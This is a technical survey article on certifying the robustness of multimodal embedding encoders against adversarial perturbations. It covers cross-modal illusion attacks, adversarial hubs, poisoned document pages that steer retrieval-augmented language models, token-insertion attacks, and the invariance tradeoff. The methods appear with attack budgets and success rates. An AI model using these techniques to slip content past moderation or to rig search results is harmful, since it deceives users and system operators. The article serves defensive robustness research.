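# Certified robustness for embedding models and the tradeoff between insufficient robustness and excessive invariance

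## Embedding models, adversarial perturbations and robustness certificates

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that turns an input such as an image, a sentence or a sound recording into a vector called its embedding. Engineers train encoders to give inputs with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions, and other software compares these vectors to search, sort or generate content. A small, deliberate change to an image can move its embedding far, even close to that of a sentence chosen by an attacker. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that small input changes cannot have such effects. Researchers first developed its methods mainly for classifiers, which return one label from a fixed list, and began adapting them to encoders in the 2020s.

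### Training on matching pairs

The standard example of an encoder for more than one kind of input is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs have the same number of coordinates and length 1, so that one can compare an image directly with a text. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

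$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it also determines the distance between them, since $\|u-v\|^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$, so vectors that are closer together are also more similar in direction.

Training proceeds in batches of N matching pairs. The encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the program fills an N × N table with the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image i to every text j. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The other N² − N cells are mismatches. For each image the training loss is

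$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, is a scaling factor that training adjusts along with everything else. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text out of the N on offer. The same calculation down the columns gives a loss for each text, and the program averages the two and changes both encoders so as to lower the result. True pairs move together and mismatches move apart, which is why the method has the name contrastive training. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image's own text had to outscore 32,767 others.

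Adding the same amount to every similarity in the table leaves this loss unchanged. The loss depends on how much higher the similarity is for the right text than for the wrong ones, so no particular cosine similarity marks a match. This is harmless in ordinary use, but it complicates proofs about the vectors.

Later encoders such as ImageBind and AudioCLIP put sounds into the same space. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* that a photograph of a dog and a recording of barking can land near each other even when the training data paired images only with text and sounds only with text. Researchers call the similarity between embeddings from two modalities (kinds of input) their alignment.

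### What other systems do with the vectors

To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", embeds the sentences, and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model is not trained on the new task. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The sentence vectors act as the fixed weights of a classifier (*Generative Models*, 2026), and a user can replace them by typing different sentences.

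Retrieval systems make the same comparison when they embed a query and return the stored items with the most similar vectors. In generation, the embedding is the input to another model, such as an image generator or a language model. An error in the embedding therefore spreads to the later steps that use it. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this for CLIP, whose embeddings are used by text-to-image generators and large vision-language models.

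### Adversarial perturbations and their size

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also make a different network, trained on other data, misclassify the image. A change computed to spoil a model's output is called an adversarial perturbation.

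Whether a perturbation is small depends on the measure. Take a picture of four pixels in two rows of two, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Reading left to right and top to bottom, let it be x = (0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5), and let δ be the list of four changes that an attacker makes. The two usual measures are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\delta_3^2+\delta_4^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

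The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If every pixel in a four-pixel image shifts by 0.1, up or down, the ℓ2 norm is 0.2 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.1. If only one pixel shifts, by 0.2, both norms are 0.2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can make either change, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits only the first.

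The gap between the two norms grows with image size. A perturbation that changes each of n values by the full ℓ∞ limit has an ℓ2 norm √n times that limit, which is a factor of 2 here and about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. A radius is therefore almost meaningless unless its norm is stated. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, the whole range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that neither norm perfectly measures what people notice.

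Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the label is the one the attacker chose. With an encoder, an untargeted attacker moves the embedding away from its starting point without controlling where it ends up, while a targeted attacker moves it toward the embedding of a chosen item. In a shared embedding space, that item can be a text or a sound. The "adversarial illusions" of Zhang and colleagues are targeted cross-modal attacks of this kind.

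### Surviving attacks and proving robustness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated set can change the output by more than a stated amount. For a classifier, this usually means that the label cannot change.

The four-pixel picture can be certified by hand. Let a classifier add up the left column, subtract the right column, and return "left brighter" if the score is positive and "right brighter" if it is negative. The picture scores (0.8 + 0.6) − (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.6. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ with w = (1, −1, 1, −1), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that change is at most $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2 = 2\|\delta\|_2$. The perturbation therefore needs an ℓ2 norm of at least 0.3 to bring the score down to zero, so every picture closer than 0.3 gets the label "left brighter", tested or not. For a linear classifier with score $w\cdot x+b$, Cohen and colleagues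 give the certified radius as $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_2$.

The radius is exact in this case, because darkening both left pixels by 0.15 and brightening both right pixels by 0.15 makes the columns tie. A larger radius would not be better. Past 0.3 the right column may be the brighter one, and a classifier that still returned "left brighter" would be excessively invariant.

Now suppose a tester without the formula attacks the classifier by altering one pixel at a time. The score does not reach zero until a pixel has moved by 0.6. The tester can correctly report that a perturbation slightly larger than 0.6 can change the label, but would be wrong by a factor of two to conclude that the classifier withstands everything smaller. An attack gives an upper limit on robustness, and a certificate gives a lower one. *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes attack and verification as approaching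 the same quantity from two sides.

Weak attacks have made real networks look more robust than they are. Defensive distillation, a defence in which one network learns from the softened outputs of another, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, which succeeded on 100% of images. The measured robustness of stronger defences also depends on the attack. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), the robust accuracy of one digit classifier was over 22 percentage points lower under a new attack than under a standard attack repeated many times.

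Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, measured both limits on the same networks. Their attack was projected gradient descent, which moves an input in small steps toward higher error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. Their certificate constructs a larger, simpler region that contains every output a perturbed input could produce, then checks that the label holds throughout that region. Because the table gives error rates, the attack provides the lower limit and the certificate provides the upper limit. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.1 for the two image sets and 0.05 for the activity data.

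| Data | Training | Error without attack | Error under attack | Certified limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | for certification | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | for certification | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity recognition | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
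| Human activity recognition | for certification | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

For the digit network with special training, the worst-case error under any attack within that budget is between 4.11% and 5.82%. For the ordinary digit network, the certified upper limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. On the clothing images, obtaining the guarantee more than doubled the error on unperturbed inputs.

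When certification fails, either the input is vulnerable or the method is too loose to show that it is safe. Exact methods can always determine which, but Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the exact problem is NP-hard, and the computation is infeasible for large networks. Practical certificates therefore accept some looseness, and some hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Randomized smoothing, which provides probabilistic certificates, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify correct labels for 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In the comparison in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the highest figure at that radius is 64.4%.

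A certified label can also be wrong. Wong and Kolter note that their proof shows only that the prediction does not change near a given input, which can be true of an incorrect prediction too.

### Why an embedding is harder to certify than a label

A classifier's label can stay the same while its score changes. In the four-pixel example, the score can fall from 0.6 to 0.01 and the label remains "left brighter". But nearly any change to the image shifts an embedding vector slightly, so a certificate cannot prove that the vector stays constant. In addition to a radius, the certificate therefore needs an embedding tolerance, which limits how far the vector may move.

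In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed embeddings for every perturbation up to a given ℓ2 size. To get a single certified radius, they set the lowest acceptable similarity at 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. This threshold is not derived from any property of the encoder, and contrastive training does not supply a better one because it depends only on how much more similar matching pairs are than competing pairs.

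How far an embedding can safely move depends on what else is nearby. Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 to its correct caption and 0.28 to a wrong one, and the two captions have similarity 0.5 to each other. An attacker who can turn the image's vector by about 8 degrees in any direction can put the wrong caption clearly ahead, even though the turned vector still has similarity 0.99 to the original. A system that only has to separate photographs from scanned invoices might withstand a much larger turn.

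The person who certifies an encoder often cannot know which of these situations will arise. A certificate for a label applies to one list of classes, and with CLIP the user writes that list after training. Each sentence added to the list creates a new boundary in the embedding space, possibly close to an image that was safe under the old list. Xia and colleagues similarly object that many existing certificates depend on a particular prediction rule, which makes them hard to reuse for an encoder that serves many tasks. An attacker does not need to know the task in advance. Zhang and colleagues misled classifiers, retrieval systems and generators with perturbations computed without reference to any of those tasks.

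Certifying the embedding itself is attractive because one proof could serve every application that can translate the tolerance into its own guarantee. The proof would still cover only the encoder. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying a whole multimodal system end to end, including how it combines inputs, generates text and follows instructions, remains a challenge. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a certifiably robust embedding may fail to stop their attacks, because of a tradeoff between insufficient robustness and excessive invariance.

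Anyone who certifies an encoder, or judges someone else's certificate, therefore has to answer several questions. Which attacks must the certificate exclude? How large can the radius be before it includes images that differ in meaning? How can one bound how far the embedding moves within that radius, whether by averaging over random noise or by limiting how much the encoder amplifies a change? When is that bound tight enough to keep an image's embedding away from that of a text or sound the attacker chooses? Does the original embedding have the right meaning? How do proven radii compare with the budgets of real attacks? What does the certificate establish about the model, and what does it leave open?

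## Stating which attacks the certificate must exclude

A certificate excludes a stated set of attacks, so its writer needs to know what attackers can already do. For multimodal encoders, the standard example is the adversarial illusion of Zhang and colleagues, an altered image or sound that people take for the original but whose embedding is close to that of an item the attacker chose from another modality.

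### The illusion attack

Let $f_I$ be the image encoder, $f_T$ the text encoder, x an image, y the target text and ε the ℓ∞ budget. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\Big[\,1-\cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),\,f_T(y)\big)\Big]$$

The formula does not refer to a downstream task, so the target may even be in a modality that the attacked system does not accept. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility application that turns photographs into spoken descriptions. It does not accept text, but an attacker can still alter a photograph so that its embedding is close to that of a chosen text.

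They tested the attack on 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label. The budgets are fractions of the brightness range, so 1/255 lets every colour value change by one step. The first row below shows the percentage of photographs that the encoder classified correctly, and the other rows show the percentage for which the target label came first.

| Image and text | ImageBind: similarity | ImageBind: ranked first | AudioCLIP: similarity | AudioCLIP: ranked first |
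|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label, no perturbation | 0.288 | 67% | 0.145 | 27% |
| Random target, no perturbation | 0.089 | 0% | 0.067 | 1% |
| Random target, 1/255 | 0.574 | 93% | 0.356 | 90% |
| Random target, 4/255 | 0.868 | 100% | 0.651 | 100% |
| Random target, 16/255 | 0.955 | 100% | 0.784 | 100% |

A single brightness step makes a photograph twice as similar to a false label as photographs normally are to their true labels. This is possible because true pairs rarely score above about 0.3, which leaves the range from there to 1 for an attacker to use.

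Audio inputs are no safer from attack. ImageBind's training included no sound-text pairs, yet perturbations of at most 0.05 on the scale of its audio input raised the average similarity to the target from 0.01 to 0.78, and the target ranked first for every recording.

The perturbed photographs do not contain the target in any ordinary sense. A separate image classifier gave the original label to 77% of them and the target label to none. But when a generator made new pictures from their ImageBind embeddings, the classifier gave the target label to 64% of the new pictures. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, repeated the measurement on the released images and got 62%. They also found an average cosine similarity of 0.11 between the embeddings of each perturbed image and its original, so the two vectors were almost perpendicular.

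### What the attacker can see

All the figures in the table come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the encoder's weights and can compute gradients. Zhang and colleagues also consider three weaker attackers. A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on other encoders and hopes it also works on the target. A query attacker can only submit inputs and read the resulting embeddings. A hybrid attacker starts from a transferred perturbation and improves it with queries.

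Perturbations computed on one version of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, succeeded on ImageBind every time if the two models shared an architecture and never otherwise. Perturbations computed on two OpenCLIP architectures together succeeded on 100% of images for ImageBind and 90% for AudioCLIP. Using only queries, the attack reached a 98% success rate on ImageBind after about 19,000 queries per image.

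Amazon's Titan was the most meaningful test because its design is secret. The query attack misled it on 15 of 50 images (30%) and the hybrid attack on 21 (42%), for roughly one dollar per image.

The query attack on ImageBind succeeded once the target ranked above the other labels, and it stopped there. The attacked images then had an average similarity of 0.261 to the target, compared with 0.291 for true pairs in the same test. So a proof that no perturbation can make an image as similar to a false text as true pairs are to each other would not have excluded these attacks.

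A certificate covers every perturbation in the permitted set, however the attacker finds it, so it applies equally to all four positions. The attacker's access still matters when interpreting attack results, because a failed query attack may only mean that the search was poor.

### Attacks on newer encoders

ImageBind and AudioCLIP are old models, and later research has changed both the attack and our understanding of which models are vulnerable to it.

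A certificate that rules out attacks aimed at one sentence does not cover other wordings of the same concept. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that an illusion aimed at "A photo of an elephant" ranks first for that exact query but drops sharply for "A walking elephant". Because attackers rarely know what a user will type, the paper's new attack targets a range of wordings. Without access to the exact target text, it succeeded in 98% of classification tests and ranked first in 78% of retrieval tests, averaged across ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE.

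Attackers have also targeted stored items rather than the user's input. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used 100 sample queries to perturb one image in a collection of 5,000 by at most 16/255. On ImageBind, this image, which they call an adversarial hub, became the top result for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, while no unperturbed image came first for more than 102. The hub's average similarity to the captions was 0.392, far below what an illusion reaches but above the 0.311 that images averaged with their own captions. Hubs aimed at a single concept, using a cluster of related captions, came first for all captions in the cluster and for 8.6% of unrelated ones.

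Newer retrieval encoders resist some of these attacks. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked systems that store document pages as images and pass the best match to a language model. They added one page, perturbed by up to 8/255, to a store of 1,000. In white-box attacks on a single question, the page always came first with CLIP. It came first in 60–80% of runs with GME-Qwen2-VL-2B and in 40–60% with ColPali-v1.3. Each figure comes from five starting images, so 60% means three out of five. The page was among the first five results in every run with GME and in at least four out of five with ColPali, so passing more than one result to the language model can make a system more vulnerable.

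A page perturbed to rank first for all questions succeeded 90–98% of the time on CLIP. It never succeeded on the two newer encoders, where it reached the top five for 5–19% of questions. Perturbations computed on other encoders never succeeded. Shereen and colleagues connect the difference between CLIP and the newer encoders to CLIP's tendency to place images and texts in separate regions, which is much weaker in the newer encoders. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also found ColPali less susceptible than another retriever, DSE, and attributes this to ColPali's more complex matching. ColPali keeps many vectors per page and adds up the best match for each part of the query. This matching cannot be the whole explanation, because GME resisted the all-questions attack too. Since ColPali uses many vectors per page, a certificate for a single vector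 would not carry over to it without further work.

Some encoders are trained to resist perturbed images. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) ran one attack against four CLIP models trained this way (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES), ordinary CLIP, and SigLIP, which is trained with a different loss. They also ran a separately trained image classifier on the perturbed images, and the last column gives the share of images for which the target was among its five best guesses.

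| Encoder | Target similarity at 4/255 | at 16/255 | at 64/255 | Target recognised at 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 2% |
| SigLIP | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1% |
| FARE | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 18% |
| TeCoA | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 27% |
| PMG | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 26% |
| TRADES | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 21% |

The robustly trained models kept the target farther away at every budget. These similarities come from an attack of only 20 steps and are not upper bounds. In a side experiment with 100 steps, the similarity at 64/255 rose to 0.63 for ordinary CLIP and 0.45 for TeCoA.

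As the last column shows, attacks on ordinary CLIP produced the highest similarity to the target but almost no recognisable trace of it, while attacks on the robust models produced lower similarity and clearer traces. Yang and Zhou found no consistent relation between the two across all six encoders. Within each robustly trained encoder, images that gained more similarity tended to show clearer traces (rank correlations from 0.24 to 0.51), but within ordinary CLIP the correlation was close to zero. They conclude that the similarity score is informative only within a single robustly trained encoder, and they separate five levels of evidence: the target the attacker intended, similarity in the attacked encoder, recognition by an independent model, effects on a downstream system, and human perception. A bound on an embedding belongs to the second level. Illusions can still be harmful, since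 a search engine built on CLIP uses CLIP's similarities.

Results on complete vision-language models, which answer in text, vary even more. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) tested perturbations of 8/255 on 100 image-text pairs against commercial models that have since been replaced. Its attack produced the target meaning in 26% of cases on Claude 3.5, compared with 7% for an earlier attack. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success of about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every perturbation budget, and of at least 26% on FastVLM. The 2% may reflect a robust model or a poorly suited attack. Since a different attack raised success on Claude 3.5 from 7% to 26%, the low rate on Phi-3.5-Vision is not enough to assume that the model is robust.

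### What the specification has to contain

The first entry is the set of changes the attacker may make. Nearly all the attacks above shift many pixels slightly, which an ℓ∞ budget describes well. But no small ℓ∞ budget covers writing words into an image, because a black letter on a white wall changes some pixels by the full range. Embeddings still respond to such writing. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) measured the distance between images with written instructions and the text of those instructions in Qwen3-VL-Embedding's embedding space. Larger distances correlated with less successful attacks on four vision-language models (absolute correlation coefficients from 0.81 to 0.93).

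Shereen and colleagues got a similar result without any perturbation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce a page for a given question, and with GME the page ranked first in every run, a higher rate than their white-box attack achieved. It is hard to call this an encoder error. The page is about the question even though its content is false, so no embedding certificate should be expected to exclude it.

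The next details to specify are the distance measure, its scale, and the point at which it applies. Most systems shrink an uploaded photograph before encoding it, so a budget for the shrunken image is not the same as one for the upload. Finding the largest budget that still excludes images with a different meaning is a separate problem, and Zhang and colleagues argue that no single ℓ∞ value solves it.

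The certifier then needs an embedding tolerance, and cannot reuse one from another encoder. True pairs have an average similarity of 0.14 in AudioCLIP, 0.29 in ImageBind and 0.47 in Titan, so a similarity of 0.4 means something different in each. A tolerance that sounds strict can also permit large changes. For a pair with ImageBind's average values, the similarity to a random target is 0.089, an angle of 85 degrees. The attack at 1/255 raised this to 0.574, or 55 degrees, which requires rotating the embedding by only 30 degrees. The threshold of 0.5 that Xia and colleagues chose allows a rotation of 60 degrees.

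The certificate must also specify what the attacker can alter. In *HV-Attack* (2025), the attacker changes only the image that the user submits, whereas a hub attack changes a stored item and leaves the query alone. The inequality to prove depends on which one changes. Changing the query image can affect its similarity to every stored item at once, so the correct item's similarity may fall while a wrong item's rises. If the attacker changes a stored image instead, only that image's similarity to the query changes, and it has to exceed the fixed similarities of the other items.

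Attackers can also alter texts. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), the attacker adds a few tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to a stored text so that it turns up for chosen image queries. With an OpenCLIP encoder, the text appeared in the first five results 40% of the time with two added tokens and 100% of the time with five. The attack did not change the images, so even a perfect certificate for the image encoder would not have helped. The certificate also normally applies only to fixed encoder weights, so it does not cover attackers who tamper with the encoder's training data.

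The last entry is which decision the certificate must protect. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on reworded targets, describe two cases that call for different guarantees. In the first, a moderation system compares uploads with private descriptions such as "a photo of a pistol". An attacker trying to get a picture of a gun past it does not care much which harmless description ranks first, so any change of the top result is a failure. In the second, a dishonest seller in an online shop wants a product picture to appear whenever buyers search for handbags, so the failure is a false match with a particular group of queries.

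Generators need another criterion because they don't rank anything. In the illusion experiments, the query attack misled ImageBind's classification on 98% of images, but none of the resulting generated pictures got the target as the classifier's first choice. When the attack used the full 100,000 queries per image, the average similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures got the target label. The same change in an embedding can therefore make one application fail completely without harming another.

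For the shop, a complete specification could read as follows. The encoders and all other listings are fixed, and the attacker knows them. For every picture x′ with $\|x'-x\|_\infty\le 8/255$, and every query q in a stated set that does not describe the product in x,

$$\cos\big(f_I(x'),f_T(q)\big)\;<\;\max_{g\in G_q}\cos\big(f_I(g),f_T(q)\big)$$

where $G_q$ contains the listed pictures that do match q. If this holds, a perturbed picture cannot take first place from the best true match.

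The seller uploads x′ and keeps x, so the certifier can only compute a radius around x′. This is still useful because distance is the same in both directions. If no change within the radius turns the embedding of x′ by more than 10 degrees, and x lies within that radius, then the two embeddings are at most 10 degrees apart. If the seller used a perturbation larger than the radius, the certificate is still true, but it doesn't limit the angle between the two embeddings.

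### Four properties that a certificate might prove

Suppose a user submits an image x and the system returns the most similar text from a store G. Let $s(x',t)$ be the cosine similarity between a permitted version x′ of the image and a text t. Let $t_0$ be the top result for the clean image, and assume this result is correct. Each property below must hold for every permitted x′.

- Embedding stability: the embedding stays near its clean position, $\cos(f_I(x'),f_I(x))\ge c$ for a stated tolerance c.
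- Top-result stability: $s(x',t_0)>s(x',t)$ for every other text t in G.
- Exclusion of a named target: $s(x',t^*)<s(x',t_0)$ for one text $t^*$ that the certifier names, whether or not it is in G.
- Exclusion of every target: $s(x',t)<s(x',t_0)$ for every t in a set T, which contains G and everything else an attacker might aim at, apart from texts that truly describe x.

For a generator, a fixed limit takes the place of $s(x',t_0)$ in the two exclusion properties.

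A two-dimensional example is enough to show how they differ. Each embedding is a direction on a circle, with the clean photograph of a leather handbag at 0 degrees. The text "leather handbag" is at +30 degrees, "canvas tote" at −36, "banknote" at −60 and "invoice" at 180. A smaller angle between two embeddings means a higher similarity.

Suppose the store contains the handbag and the tote, and a certificate guarantees that an attack turns the photograph's embedding by at most 5 degrees, which keeps its cosine similarity to the original at 0.996 or higher. Even with embedding stability this tight, an attacker who turns the embedding to −5 degrees puts it 35 degrees from the handbag and 31 degrees from the tote, so the search wrongly returns the tote first.

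If the store contains only the handbag and the invoice, the photograph's embedding can turn by 50 degrees either way and the handbag still comes first, so the top result is stable under a very loose bound. But at −50 degrees the embedding is 10 degrees from "banknote" and 80 from the photograph's own caption. The search result stays the same only because nobody has stored "banknote" yet. An image generator that works from the same embedding doesn't choose from stored texts, so this turn could still change its output.

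Suppose the certifier names "banknote" as the target and proves that the photograph cannot turn by more than 10 degrees. At −10 degrees, the photograph is 40 degrees from the handbag and 50 from the banknote, so the certificate excludes the banknote. It does not exclude the tote, which is only 26 degrees away.

Each successive property rules out a wider range of outcomes, but a later property does not always imply an earlier one. For a target already in the store, top-result stability implies exclusion. Exclusion of every target implies top-result stability, except that two correct texts may swap places. Exclusion of every target does not imply embedding stability. If the photograph's embedding turns 25 degrees toward its own caption, it breaks the 5-degree limit, but the caption is then 5 degrees away and the nearest wrong text is 61 degrees away. Zhang and colleagues discuss a definition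 of robustness in which inputs within one distance of each other must have embeddings within another distance. This is embedding stability, and it excludes an illusion only if the tolerance is small enough for the texts in question.

Whether every target can be excluded depends heavily on the set T. Proving it for 25,000 captions one at a time covers only those captions, but a user can type a new one. If T contains every direction in the embedding space, the property fails even without an attack. In ImageBind, an average photograph is about 73 degrees from its true label, and countless directions lie closer to the photograph. The classification is correct only because no competing label lies in one of those closer directions. An attacker who can write texts can try to place one there, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* gives the low similarity between images and their correct captions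 as the likely reason so few added tokens were enough.

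## Choosing a perturbation radius between too little robustness and too much invariance

A larger certified radius rules out more attacks, but it also covers more images with a different meaning. If the radius around a photograph of a goldfinch is large enough to include a photograph of a pineapple, a label certificate guarantees the same label for both. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that no single radius gives a classifier enough robustness without also causing excessive invariance. Zhang and colleagues apply the argument to encoders, where it holds in a weaker form because an embedding, unlike a label, can change slightly within the radius.

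### Two kinds of error near one input

Whether a change of label is an error depends on what the picture shows, so the definitions need a reference labeller, which the paper calls the oracle, to judge what it shows. In practice, the reference labeller is a group of people who either assign a picture to a class or reject it as unrecognisable. O(x) is their answer and f(x) is the classifier's. The definitions start from an image x that the classifier gets right.

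- A sensitivity-based adversarial example is an input x* for which $\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$ and $f(x^*)\neq f(x)$.
- An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* for which $\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$, $f(x^*)=f(x)$ and $O(x^*)\neq O(x)$, provided that people can still assign x* to a class.

Sensitivity-based adversarial examples indicate insufficient robustness, while invariance-based ones indicate excessive invariance. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a classifier with excessive invariance still labels the image a 3.

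The sensitivity definition does not include O(x*), the label people would give the perturbed input, which amounts to assuming that this label stays the same everywhere within ε. If the assumption holds, no invariance-based example exists within ε and the two errors remain separate. Otherwise, the usual robustness test penalizes a classifier for changing its label where the image's meaning changes.

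### Why every radius fails at a misaligned input

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the reference labeller if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Ordinary norms are not aligned in this sense. For example, a photograph might show a cup with brightness 0.6 on a table with brightness 0.35. Painting over the cup in the colour of the table leaves an empty table but changes no pixel by more than 0.25. Brightening the whole photograph by 0.3 keeps the cup. In the ℓ∞ norm, the original is therefore closer to the picture of the empty table than to the brightened picture of the cup.

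No single radius works for both the brightened cup and the empty table. A radius below 0.25 does not cover the brightened cup, so the classifier may get it wrong, but any larger radius, or 0.25 itself, forces the classifier to call the empty table a cup.

The same argument applies in general. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into a valid example of another class, and let $x_2$ be the resulting example. If the distance is misaligned at $x$, some input $x_1$ of the same class as $x$ is farther from $x$ than $x_2$ is. A classifier certified at $x$ only for radii below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ may misclassify $x_1$, while one certified beyond $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must misclassify $x_2$.

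The argument is weaker for $x_1$ than for $x_2$, because the classifier may fail on $x_1$ but doesn't have to. A perfect classifier labels both correctly, and its certified radius at $x$ ends just short of $\varepsilon^*(x)$. So the argument limits how much a distance-based guarantee can cover, not how good a classifier can be. Using a different radius for each image and stopping it at $\varepsilon^*(x)$ prevents excessive invariance, but still leaves $x_1$ outside the guarantee.

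The paper's Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance, the obvious remedy, is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Suppose someone has an aligned distance for handwritten digits. They can measure the distance from a new picture to one labelled picture of each digit and choose the label of the nearest. This label is always right, because the picture with the matching digit must be the closest. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if they have the same class and 1 if they do not.

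Such a distance is possible under the lemma, but anyone who had one would have little need for the network they were trying to certify.

### A certified digit classifier against human judgement

To test whether real models have this problem, Tramèr and colleagues tried to change what handwritten digits mean while staying within the norm limits that robust models withstand. They used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to resist large perturbations.

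The automated attack searches the training set for a digit of a different class that resembles the original after small rotations, shifts and resizing. It then moves the original toward that digit as far as an ℓ∞ budget allows. A variant tries to minimize the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm) by grouping the differing pixels into clusters and keeping only the clusters that matter. Its successful attacks changed about 26 of 784 pixels on average.

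The automated attack produced 100 pictures for each setting, and one of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. In the table, a new label counts if at least 70% of the people agreed on it. The last two columns give the share of the relabelled pictures on which each model agreed with the new label.

| Change to the digit | People agree on a new label | Ordinary model agrees | Model trained against ℓ∞ 0.3 agrees |
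|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, automated | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – |

The 0% in the second row is based on only about 20 pictures, but that row is the fairest comparison because its pictures lie within the budget the robust model was trained for. The ordinary model did better in every row where the paper reports both.

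The most relevant test for a certifier used a model proven to keep the original label for 87% of MNIST test images under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated pictures at that limit, the model kept the original test label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with people on 12%.

These figures are consistent because a model that almost never changes its answer is wrong about as often as people change theirs, which was 37% of the time for the automated pictures and 88% for the handmade ones. The proof is mathematically correct, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge, but "certified accuracy" compares each perturbed picture with the label of the original, so it counts an unchanged answer as right even when most people would call it wrong.

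The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a radius well below the extreme budget of 0.4 avoids excessive invariance. Models trained against larger perturbations did steadily worse on the relabelled digits, and even training with budgets below 0.1 made models worse than the ordinary one. A model trained at 0.2 had both too little robustness and too much invariance at 0.3. It withstood only 6% of standard attacks at that distance, yet it was more vulnerable than the ordinary model to changes of meaning at 0.3 and above. These results concern training, however. A proof with a small radius still makes no false guarantee if people see no change of meaning within that radius.

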